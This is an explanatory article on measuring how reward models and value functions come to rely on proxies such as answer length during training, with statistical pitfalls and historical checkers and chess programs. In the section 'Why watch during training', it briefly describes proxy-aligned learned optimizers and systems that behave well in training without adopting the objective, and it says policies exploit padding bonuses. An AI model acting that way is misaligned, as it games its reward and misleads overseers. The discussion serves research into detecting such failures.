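# How the considerations behind a learned value or reward estimate change during training

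## What a learned evaluator is and what it means for it to rely on something

A learned evaluator is a neural network that takes in a situation or a piece of text and returns a number for how good it is. Chess programs use evaluators to judge positions, and companies that build chatbots use them to rank answers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the scoring rule by adjusting the network's parameters, often millions or billions of them, until the scores fit the data. The resulting rule is very hard to work out from the parameters.

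To find out what a score depends on, researchers try to break it down into named considerations, such as the material balance in a chess position or the length of an answer. A consideration's weight is the number that a given method assigns to its contribution. Weights can change, so researchers can repeat the measurement on copies of the network saved during training to see whether an evaluator that started with a crude consideration kept relying on it or moved on to a better one.

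### Policies, value functions and reward models

Evaluators come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the parts with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy chooses the action, for example by turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it. In a chatbot, the policy is the network that writes the answers.

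A value function estimates the reward that the agent will collect from a given state onward:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A room at 66°F gets no reward yet, but it has a higher value than a room at 40°F because it will reach the target sooner. To train a value function, a program lets the agent act, adds up the rewards that followed each state, and nudges the parameters to move the estimate towards that sum. Developers call a value function the critic when they train it alongside a separate policy.

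The sum depends on how the agent behaves. A room at 69°F is worth a great deal under a sensible policy but little under one that flips the heater at random, because random switching will soon let the temperature drift away from the target. So even a perfectly accurate value function has to change as the policy improves, and a shift in its weights may reflect only that improvement.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses one network with two outputs, a policy and a value function. The network starts with random parameters and adjusts its value output towards the results of its self-play games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe a training run of a million steps, with a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, saved every thousand steps. They used the checkpoints to follow the weights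 through the run and found that material dominated early, while king safety and mobility became important only late.

A chatbot has no final score to learn from, so developers collect comparisons. A person or another AI model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To build a reward model, the developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train the model to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.

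The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry rule. It assumes that each answer has a positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is written as e raised to the score r, the fraction simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95. Training lowers the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair that the model ranks correctly by three points has a loss of 0.05, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point has a loss of 1.31, so the mistakes drive most of the training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory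 of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a single score means nothing by itself. Training also can't teach the evaluator how to score a property that both answers in every pair share, so the choice of pairs determines much of what it learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the rejected answers may come from an earlier checkpoint of the same chatbot. If that checkpoint wrote shorter answers, length alone would distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one in much of the data.

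### Proxies and intended factors

Suppose a school trains a network to grade essays, using several thousand that teachers have already marked. Word count, spelling and the strength of the argument are all considerations, because we can define and measure each separately (the last with some difficulty) and each may influence the grade. The school wants the grade to depend on the argument, so the argument is an intended factor. But pupils with more to say tend to write more, so the long essays in the training data are mostly good ones. Length is therefore a proxy, because it correlates with essay quality in the training data but isn't what the school wants to reward.

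A network that only counted words would agree with the teachers much of the time. Its fault would show on a shifted test set, where essays are chosen so that the proxy no longer tracks the intended factor, such as long essays that ramble and short ones that argue well. Whether length is a proxy depends on what the designers want to measure, not on anything inside the network. If the exercise were to write as much as possible in ten minutes, length would be the intended factor.

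### Information, correlation and reliance

"The grader uses length" can mean three things. The network may contain information about length, which a researcher can check with a probe, a small second model that learns to predict the word count from the grader's internal activations. The score may correlate with length, so that longer essays get higher grades on average. Or length may affect the grade causally, so that the grade would rise if the essay got longer and everything else stayed the same. Reliance is the third of these, and it is what a pupil tempted to pad an essay needs to know about. Neither a successful probe nor a correlation establishes it.

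Networks hold plenty of information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and trained some of them only on sentence pairs in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help. Probes on those finished networks still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and probes on networks trained on mixed tenses did at most about two points better. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In networks that started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense was only 60 to 63 per cent. Reward models also start from previously trained networks, so a successful probe on a reward model is weak evidence that the model relies on the information recovered.

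The gap can last through a whole training run. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at six sizes and eight points in training. By step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study, a probe could read the variable almost perfectly at every size. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured whether the model's lead for the designated answer changed. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the push had no more effect than a push in a random direction. It reduced the lead in four early combinations and increased it in one.

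These are language models, not evaluators, and one push at one layer is a fairly weak test. The largest model's answers did come to track the variable, rising from near chance at the start to 0.909 at the last checkpoint on a scale where 1 is perfect, so presumably the information reached the output by some route that the probe's direction missed. Still, someone with only the probe results would have concluded that the model was using the variable by step 1,000, long before its answers began to track it.

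*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in networks trained on strings of balanced brackets. Probes find the nesting depth early in training, yet deleting the directions that the probes read has almost no effect on behaviour. Conversely, a failed probe does not rule out reliance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the network's answer even though probes found little about the count in them.

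Correlation misleads in a different way, because considerations occur together in the data. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) created a case with a known answer by misspelling some words in film reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model gave those reviews lower scores on average, so comparing the averages would suggest that it penalises opening vowels. It was actually reacting to the typos, and one review scored −7.6 with them and −5.6 without.

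A better measure of reliance on a property is the average of R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀), where R is the evaluator's score, x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are the same response with and without the property. Reber and colleagues approximated such pairs by having a language model rewrite the responses. For several leading, fully trained reward models, simply comparing the scores of long and short responses gave much larger effects for length than the rewrites did. A simple comparison can also hide an effect. If the long essays in a test set were also badly spelled, a bonus for length and a penalty for misspelling could cancel, and the score would show no correlation with length even though the evaluator relies on it.

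Even the causal question does not always have a clear answer, because some considerations cannot change alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacker. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so any test of "the queen can be captured" also tests something else. One can instead change the network's activations and leave the board as it is, but that may put the network into states that never occur in play, where its output means little. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that their probes measure only correlation.

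### What can become of a proxy

An early checkpoint of the essay grader might award two points for every hundred words and nothing for the argument. With more training, the points for length may fall to zero while the points for argument rise, so that the intended factor replaces the proxy. The grader may instead learn to reward a good argument while still awarding two points per hundred words, so that the intended factor is added but the proxy keeps its weight. Or length may stay dominant, and the argument may never count for much.

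It is easy to mistake joining for replacement, since in both cases the grader agrees with the teachers more often than before. Weights expressed as shares make the confusion worse. Say that a typical difference in length still moves the grade by two points and a typical difference in argument now moves it by six. Length's share has dropped from the whole to a quarter, and a chart of shares would show a proxy in steep decline, while padding pays exactly what it always did. The way to tell is to intervene, padding the same essays and scoring them at every checkpoint, or to run each checkpoint on a shifted test set. (Weights usually come from regression, which fits the score as a sum of considerations and brings errors of its own.)

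Training does not necessarily push the grader to stop using length as it learns to assess the argument. As long as length helps predict the teachers' marks beyond what the grader already extracts from the argument, dropping length would make its predictions worse.

### Why watch during training

Much of the worry about proxies in AI safety stems from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers trained systems that search for actions that score well on an internal objective, and calls a system proxy aligned if that objective is a stand-in for the one used in training. The two objectives can differ. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes, so the rewards cannot show which goal the agent has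 learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the red objects as skillfully as it once reached the doors.

Most evaluators do not search in this way, but other systems optimise against them. For example, a chatbot's policy is trained to raise the reward model's score, so if padding an answer raises the score, training favours padding.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest, in what they call an informal argument, that systems will tend to become competent at pursuing proxies first and may only later come to pursue the real objective. If so, there is a transition to look for. But they point out that a system might come to model the training objective without adopting it, and might then behave well in training for other reasons. For a learned evaluator, this suggests only that the proxy may still be present when knowledge of the intended factor appears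 at some checkpoint.

Hubinger's later essay *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes inspection transparency, which is understanding a trained model by examining it, from training process transparency, which is understanding when and why particular features emerge. He argues that developers who cannot see how training changes a network's internals have to get those internals right on the first try, and he doubts that people are good at that. This is a strategic judgement, not an experimental result. He adds that understanding the process requires being able to understand the model at one point at least, so a method that gives wrong results on a finished network will also give wrong results on its checkpoints.

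There are also practical reasons to examine an evaluator early in training. Developers can change the data or stop a run before it has used much compute. In AlphaZero, the value estimate guides the search that produces the next batch of training games, so a crude early estimate affects the data the network later learns from. A finished essay grader that ignores length may have relied on it earlier in training and then stopped, or may never have relied on it. Telling these histories apart requires checkpoints from a single run. The difference matters to a school whose own grader still relies on length, because only the first history suggests that more training might help.

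## How the weight of a consideration is estimated and how the estimate misleads

To track the weight of length through training, researchers have to estimate it at each checkpoint, because no parameter in a reward model is labeled "length". They can regress the scores on measured considerations, build the evaluator with a separate output for each part of the reward, divide a score among the network's internal parts, or change something and see how far the score moves. These methods measure different things, so they can give quite different numbers for the same checkpoint.

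### Regression on measured considerations

For a regression, the researcher measures a set of test answers on the considerations of interest, runs the checkpoint to get their scores, and finds the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that bring

w₁ × (first consideration) + w₂ × (second consideration) + … + constant

as close as possible to those scores. This needs no access to the inside of the network. It is also cheap enough to repeat over a whole run, which is how McGrath and colleagues followed material and king safety in AlphaZero.

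Weights in raw units are hard to compare. A reward model might add 0.01 points per word and half a point per grade on a five-point helpfulness scale, but those numbers don't show which consideration matters more. So researchers usually standardise each consideration by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. The weight then gives the change in score when the consideration rises by one standard deviation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regressed the rewards of language models on features of their text, and standardised the rewards as well to make the weights comparable across three training environments.

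A regression weight describes how the score varies with one consideration when the others on the list are held fixed. It equals reliance on that consideration only if the list includes every relevant factor correlated with it, the measurements are good, and the contributions simply add up. The same list can also explain the scores well in one environment and poorly in another. In *Safety Training Modulates*, a judge's rating of harmfulness accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in reward in one environment and 5 per cent in another.

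### Separate outputs for parts of the reward

Suppose a designer rewards a simulated spacecraft for landing and charges it for fuel. The expected total is the expected landing reward plus the expected fuel cost, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

V(s) = V_landing(s) + V_fuel(s)

The designer can therefore train one output for each part and read off the contributions at every checkpoint without fitting anything. Experiments with the simulated tasks Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker have used this method. Some reward models have a similar structure. ArmoRM, one of two reward models that Nadaf (2026) examined in *reward-lens*, has outputs for 19 objectives and combines them in proportions that depend on the prompt.

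The designer has to choose the parts before training, so this method can't be used on an ordinary evaluator that has already been trained. The split is exact, but it separates the score according to what each output predicts, which may differ from what the output relies on to make that prediction. For example, an output called "helpfulness" can rely on length, so an increase in its contribution during training would not show that helpfulness had come to determine more of the score.

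### Attribution to internal parts

An ordinary reward model computes its score in a last step that is simple arithmetic. It multiplies the network's final internal state h, a list of several thousand numbers, by a list of weights w and adds a constant: r = w·h + b. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, h is a running total to which every layer adds something. The score therefore splits into one contribution per component:

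r = w·(starting state) + w·(what component 1 adds) + w·(what component 2 adds) + … + b

Nadaf applied this to two models, ArmoRM and Skywork, each with 64 components in 32 layers. Researchers can also split h into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild h from a small number of recurring patterns.

The contributions add up exactly to the score, but a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. If component A adds 0.1 to the score directly, and component B reads A's output and adds 5, attribution gives A 0.1 points and B 5. But removing A also removes B's input, so the score falls by 5.1. Removing a component with a large contribution can also have little effect, because other components make up for the loss.

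Nadaf tested how much this matters by replacing each component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one. On one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer had the largest attribution, 5.60 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. The largest effect, 30.31 points, came from the first layer. The rank correlation between attribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean that both ranked the components in the same order. Each average covers only three pairs of answers, so the exact figures mean little, but they don't support using attribution in place of an intervention.

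### Intervention on the input or the network

Nadaf's replacement test is an example of patching. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, defines patching as replacing an activation with one from a different input. Ablation instead sets the activation to zero or to an average. The survey calls such methods rigorously causal but computationally intensive, and Nadaf's timings support the point about computation. On one processor, attribution took about 10 seconds per pair of answers, while patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes. For a single pair over a run with a thousand checkpoints, attribution would take roughly three hours and patching roughly three weeks. Patching also shows only that a component matters, not whether it has anything to do with length.

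Changing the answer itself tests the named consideration directly, but it is hard to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues told a language model to change only whether misspelled film reviews opened with a vowel, but the model also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore attribute the penalty for typos to the opening vowel. Instead, they had the model rewrite the rewrite, which restored the vowel but not the typos, and compared the two rewritten versions. For one such review, both versions got the same score, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero.

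This works if the stray changes are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from the property under test. The first condition probably holds less well for length, since a model tends to add information when it lengthens an answer and remove it when it shortens one. Still, input interventions suit the study of training well because the rewrites don't depend on the evaluator, so researchers can make them once and score them at every checkpoint. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

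### Length and helpfulness at a correlation of 0.9

The commonest way for a regression to mislead is to leave out a consideration. Take a reward model whose score is exactly

score = a × length + b × helpfulness

with both considerations standardised, and suppose that they correlate at 0.9 in the test answers. At an early checkpoint a = 1 and b = 0, so the model scores length alone. At a late one a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Helpfulness has taken over most of the weight that length had, which is nearly the replacement that designers hope for.

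A researcher who overlooks length regresses the score on helpfulness alone. An answer that is one standard deviation more helpful is also, on average, 0.9 standard deviations longer, so the regression weight is b + 0.9a, where b is the model's actual weight on helpfulness and a is its actual weight on length. That gives 0.90 at the early checkpoint and 0.98 at the late one. The researcher would conclude that the model relied on helpfulness from the start and barely changed, when it initially didn't rely on helpfulness. A researcher who measured only length would get weights of 1.00 and 0.92 and wrongly conclude that the model's reliance on length as a proxy barely fell.

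| Estimate | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True weight of length | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| True weight of helpfulness | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness alone, correlation 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Length alone, correlation 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness alone, correlation 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The last row comes from a shifted test set in which long answers are no more helpful than short ones. The term 0.9a is therefore zero, and even the careless regression estimates the weight of length correctly. But a shifted test set removes only the correlations that its makers thought of. If its long answers still have more bullet points, the estimated weight of length will include any bonus for bullet points.

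The other remedy is to put both considerations into the regression. On average this gives the true weights, at a price in precision. Real scores also depend on things that neither consideration captures, and these act as noise. When two considerations correlate at ρ, the standard error of each weight, which measures its typical error from one sample to another, grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − ρ²) = 1 / √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.3

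If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 100 test answers, the standard error of each weight is 0.23 instead of 0.10, which is too large to distinguish length's weight late in training, 0.2, from zero. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 530 answers. A sample that overstates the weight of length also tends to understate the weight of helpfulness, so the sum of the weights, a + b, has a standard error of only 0.10, while the difference, a − b, has one of 0.45. The regression therefore estimates the total weight quite well, but it poorly estimates how that total is divided between the two considerations, which is what shows whether one has replaced the other.

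Something similar happens with real data. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes on Compar:IA, a French site where people compare answers from two chatbots. One estimate of the effect of formatting fell from 20.4 per cent to 11.0 per cent when the regression included length and features of the language as well as formatting. Accuracy on the data used to fit the model rose only from 63.5 to 64.2 per cent, so comparing accuracy would barely have revealed that the first estimate was nearly twice the second. The voters were people, so these results don't show how a trained evaluator behaves, but reward models learn from comparisons of this kind.

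### Considerations that are badly measured

Word count can be measured exactly, but helpfulness has to be estimated by raters or a proxy, and both are noisy. Noise in a measure pulls its regression weight towards zero. If the measure is the true value plus random error, the weight is multiplied by the fraction of the measure's variance that comes from the true value.

When considerations correlate, measurement error in one also distorts the estimated weight of the other. At the late checkpoint, the true weights are 0.2 for length and 0.8 for helpfulness. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance in measured helpfulness is real, which would be respectable for human ratings. With both considerations in the regression and standardised as measured, the estimated weights are 0.61 for length and 0.39 for helpfulness, which reverses their order. Measured length is a good guide to true helpfulness in these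 data, so the regression attributes some of the effect of helpfulness to length. At the early checkpoint the regression still correctly gives 1 for length and 0 for helpfulness, so the researcher would conclude that length had lost some weight but still outweighed helpfulness. More data would not help, since the error is in the measurement and not in the sampling. A test set without the correlation would help a good deal, giving length its true weight of 0.2 and helpfulness 0.72.

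In work on proxies, this measurement error is likely to make the proxies look more persistent than they are, because crude considerations such as length and piece counts are easy to measure, while intended factors such as helpfulness and king safety are hard to measure.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of measure, though it studied people's ratings, not a trained evaluator. In the data, 1,396 people said how much they valued seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The study tested whether people who said they valued an attribute gave it more weight when rating, so the coefficients describe how far stated priorities shift an attribute's weight, not the weight itself.

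The average coefficient depended on how the attributes were measured. It was 0.00 with simple text measures, 0.33 with combinations of twelve text features fitted to how other participants had perceived the answers, and 0.85 with other participants' average opinion of the language model that wrote the answer. A researcher with only the simple text measures would have concluded that what people say they want has no bearing on what they reward.

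Noise may not be the whole explanation. The third measure averages over many raters and describes a model rather than a single answer, and the statistical tests could not distinguish the middle figure from either of the others. But the text measures were certainly poor. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and had almost no association with how factual people found an answer (0.01 on a standardised scale). Length had a stronger association (0.09), although it was not intended to measure factuality. Length also had the largest weight of any text feature in the ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Some of that weight may reflect qualities that the other measures missed.

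### Scores that grow during training

Weights can rise at every checkpoint even if the evaluator's preferences stay the same. The usual loss for reward models falls by more than four fifths when the better answer's lead over the worse one grows from one point to three, according to figures in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a study of ways to train these models. Tripling every score therefore lowers the loss on pairs that are already ranked correctly, without changing the ranking.

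Wrongly ranked pairs limit this growth, because tripling the scores also more than doubles the loss on a pair the model gets wrong by one point. If all leads had the same size and the model ranked a fraction q of pairs correctly, the loss would be lowest at a lead of log(q / (1 − q)), which is 1.4 points at 80 per cent accuracy and 2.9 points at 95 per cent. So as the model gets better at ranking its training pairs, its scores spread out and all its weights grow with them.

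In the length example, suppose that the scores at the late checkpoint have also grown sixfold, so the weights are now 1.2 and 4.8. A chart of raw weights would show reliance on length rising from 1 to 1.2, even though length's share of the total weight has fallen from 100 per cent to 20. The same problem can arise when a value function has a bounded output. AlphaZero's value lies between −1 and 1, but McGrath and colleagues fit it by passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped function, so the weights inside that function can grow as the values move towards the extremes.

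The remedy is to compare shares, or to divide by the spread of the scores at each checkpoint. This is even more important when comparing models, because their scores can be on very different scales. Depending on the kind of answer, the average gap between better and worse answers was 4.5 to 9.4 points for Nadaf's Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

Whether the share or the raw weight matters in practice depends on how developers use the score. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a policy-training method that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every score by six then changes practically nothing, and the policy responds to the relative weights. Without this division, a larger raw bonus for length pushes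 the policy more strongly towards long answers. A share also falls whenever another weight rises, so it is safest to report both the share and the raw weight.

### Test data that change as the policy improves

Estimated weights can change even when the evaluator does not, if each checkpoint is tested on answers from the current policy. Those answers are readily available and are the ones the evaluator will have to judge, but the relationships between their features change during training. For example, if a reward model is frozen at an early state with all its weight on length, and the correlation between length and helpfulness in the answers falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the coefficient in a regression on helpfulness alone also falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Standardising can also make a fixed weight appear to change. A bonus of 0.01 points per word is worth one point per standard deviation when the standard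 deviation of answer length is 100 words, but only 0.3 points once the policy has settled into a habit and the standard deviation is 30 words.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the first effect with a sentiment classifier, which they chose because length should hardly affect its output. They drew several equal-sized sets of film reviews, with a stronger correlation between length and positive sentiment in each successive set. When they simply compared long reviews with short ones, the estimated effect of length rose with the correlation, even though the classifier never changed. The estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

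Scoring one fixed set of answers at every checkpoint, and standardising with that set's averages and standard deviations, avoids this problem. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games instead of AlphaZero's own games for this reason. However, a fixed set may contain few examples of whatever the late policy has learned to do, so a new proxy that only this policy exploits could go unnoticed. A second fixed set, collected from the late policy and also scored at the early checkpoints, would supply those examples. Even with both sets, some changes in a value function will merely reflect a better policy.

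### Considerations that interact

A single weight assumes that an extra hundred words are worth the same in every answer. Suppose instead that

score = 0.5 × length + 0.5 × helpfulness − 0.3 × length × helpfulness

Length now has a weight of 0.8 in an answer one standard deviation less helpful than average and 0.2 in an answer one standard deviation more helpful. A regression without the product term gives a weight somewhere in between, depending on the mix of answers. If the test answers become more helpful over time, the estimated weight of length falls even though the evaluator has not changed. Interventions have the same problem. Reber and colleagues point out that the average effect of removing a property from answers that have it can differ substantially from the effect of adding it to answers that lack it.

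People's ratings show interactions. In Chen and colleagues' data, the weight of length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in the length of the user's request, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics.

In principle, any score can be written as a constant, plus a term for each consideration, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all of them together. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this to justify a value network for teams of game-playing agents that includes no terms beyond pairs. The network turns what an agent has seen into a small set of learned concepts. It gives each concept one weight for its own importance and another for how it combines with other agents' concepts, and it recalculates both in every situation. These changing weights are probably more accurate than one fixed number per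 concept, but they are harder to follow over training. In a regression, the number of pairs also grows quickly. Twenty considerations make 190 pairs, many of them strongly correlated with each other, so the estimates lose even more precision than they do with correlated single considerations. A modest compromise is to estimate the weight of length separately for good and bad answers and see whether both weights fall.

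### Good prediction and sound behaviour

Researchers often judge a decomposition by how much of the score's variance it accounts for. In the length example, the regression that leaves out length accounts for 81 per cent at the early checkpoint and 99 per cent at the late one. The regression on length alone still accounts for 87 per cent at the late checkpoint, when the true weight of length has fallen to 0.2. All three would pass for good fits, but their weights are wrong. When the considerations are correlated in the test data, a close fit is little reason to trust the weights, although a poor fit is still a reason to distrust them.

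How well an evaluator fits its target is no better a guide to what it relies on, or even to whether training is going well. Kim and colleagues trained language models to attempt a task, reflect on the attempt and edit a list of tips for the next one. In one version, which used a critic to estimate the reward to come, training broke down. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, this version's best-of-three test score reached 0.66 before its average training reward fell below 0.05. Yet late in each run, after the reward had collapsed, the critic's estimates accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the rewards that followed (an explained variance above 0.95).

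Kim and colleagues measured explained variance on the training batch, which may overstate the critic's accuracy, and they trained each version only once. But a critic can be accurate while the policy fails, since a policy that reliably fails can be easy to predict. A developer who watched only the explained variance would have thought the run was healthy.

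## Checkers and chess programs with hand-written evaluation terms

If an evaluator is itself a weighted sum, nobody has to estimate its weights. In the early game-playing programs, a programmer wrote down the considerations and gave each a coefficient. Training changed only the coefficients, which anyone could print out after any game. These programs date from the 1950s to about 2000, and as players they are history. They still show how much one can learn from weights that are known exactly. (Hand-written terms later found a second use, when researchers used those of the chess program Stockfish to study AlphaZero.)

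### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a polynomial:

score = piece advantage + c₁ × (term 1) + … + c₁₆ × (term 16)

Each term compared the two sides on one property, such as the number of squares a side could move to or the number of its men in the centre. Samuel supplied 38 terms besides piece advantage. The polynomial used 16 at a time, and the other 22 formed a reserve list.

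The program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same coefficients for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move by comparing the score it had given its previous position with the score it got for the current one by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had presumably been too low, so the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of the difference between the two scores, and it set the coefficients from these correlations. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of a reinforcement learning textbook, counts this among the first effective uses of temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction towards a later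 one.

If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's coefficients. After Alpha lost a few games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero to get its learning unstuck.

After every move, the program gave a mark to the term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. This happened on average once every eight moves, so a rejected term returned to use after about 176 moves.

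Samuel deliberately fixed the weight on piece advantage, so the program never changed it. Counting pieces is a proxy, since a player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move. The learning rule only made scores agree with later scores. A polynomial that counted the squares on the board would have achieved perfect agreement, because that number never changes. Piece advantage tied the scores to winning, and if its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to give its pieces away. Because Samuel held the weight fixed, we can't tell from his records whether the program would have come to rely on piece advantage less.

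"Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers" (1959) reports that the program's learned coefficients changed a great deal during training. In a first series of 28 games, which began with equal weights, at least 20 different terms had the largest coefficient at some point. Two of them later had the largest coefficient again, but with the opposite sign. The term with the largest coefficient changed at least 14 times in the first seven games and at least four times in the last seven. Over the series, the program's play improved from extremely poor to better than average, even though its weights had not yet settled.

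Samuel then made several changes. The program now corrected its coefficients less when a position turned out better than expected, because the opponent might have blundered, and it replaced terms a quarter as often. The second series was much more stable. After 42 games and 1,039 rounds of adjustment, the leading term was a yes-or-no combination of mobility and control of the centre, with a correlation of 0.45. The twelfth had a correlation of 0.10. Samuel converted correlations into powers of two, which gave these terms coefficients of 2¹⁸ and 2⁴ and turned a ratio of 4.5 into one of about 16,000. Much of the leading term's apparent dominance therefore came from the conversion. The coefficients also rested on different amounts of evidence, since the program had adjusted the leading term 84 times and the seventh term, for advancing men, 739 times.

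In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the polynomial with what he called signature tables, which he thought much better. An unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), reports that the tables never fulfilled his hopes. It also says that learning with the polynomial had soon reached a plateau, and that the program had to credit or blame all the polynomial's terms more or less indiscriminately.

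### Chess piece values learned from self-play

Beal and Smith (1997) used a chess program that evaluated positions by material alone. It had five coefficients, one for each kind of piece except the king, and learned them from games against itself. Smith (1999) gives the details in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. Every piece started with a value of 1. A sigmoid turned the material balance into a predicted chance of winning, so with a pawn at 0.60, a lead of two pawns meant a 77 per cent chance. After each game, the program adjusted the values to bring its earlier predictions closer to the later ones and to the result.

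The queen's value soon rose above the others, and within a few hundred games all five pieces were in their usual order of value, except for brief periods when the knight was above the bishop. Smith ran the experiment five times, for 10,000 games each. With the pawn set to 1, the final values were 2.6 to 3.0 for the knight, 3.1 to 3.6 for the bishop, 4.6 to 5.3 for the rook and 11.0 to 12.8 for the queen. Beginners' books give 3, 3, 5 and 9. In matches of 2,000 games, programs using the learned values scored 58 or 59 per cent against programs using the textbook ones.

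A piece's learned value depends partly on the search that uses it. Those runs searched four half-moves ahead. With a search of three, the knight came out at 1.75 pawns and the queen at 8.1. These values also beat the textbook ones, scoring 60 per cent when both sides searched three half-moves ahead. Fixed-depth searches often behave differently at odd and even depths, and Smith thinks this is probably because the evaluations are biased for or against the player to move.

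Whether a program learns useful values depends partly on how well it plays. When Smith had the program choose its moves at random, it learned no useful values in 10,000 games. When its search was too shallow to be reliable, it learned slowly and erratically, apparently because a side that won material often failed to win the game.

In these runs, a crude count of pieces became a more accurate one. The evaluator had only material terms, so the runs can't show a shift from material to other considerations.

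### KnightCap

KnightCap, a chess program that learned by playing on internet servers, started with an evaluation that counted only material. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2001), in *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, set its initial weights to 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook, 12 for a queen and zero for everything else. Material could lose influence as training changed the other weights. The later version had 1,468 weights for each of four stages of the game, many of them for a particular piece on a particular square.

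Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, call their learning rule TDLeaf(λ). At each move, the program searches for the best line of play for both sides and scores the position at the end of it, called the leaf. If V is that score, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, the error at move t is

dₜ = V(leaf at move t + 1) − V(leaf at move t)

and after the game each weight w changes by

α × sum over moves of [slope of V(leaf at move t) with respect to w] × [dₜ + λdₜ₊₁ + λ²dₜ₊₂ + …]

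The slope is how much the score would change if w rose slightly. It is zero when the feature is absent from the leaf, so only positions that contain a feature can change its weight. The number α sets the size of the steps. Each score moves towards the next one when λ is 0 and towards the final result when λ is 1. Baxter and colleagues, like Samuel, guarded against learning from blunders. They ignored any improvement in the score unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move.

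KnightCap's rating rose from 1650, the level of an average club player, to 2150, the level of a master, in 308 games over three days. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 50, and two repeats of the experiment gave similar improvements, so the gain was not due to chance.

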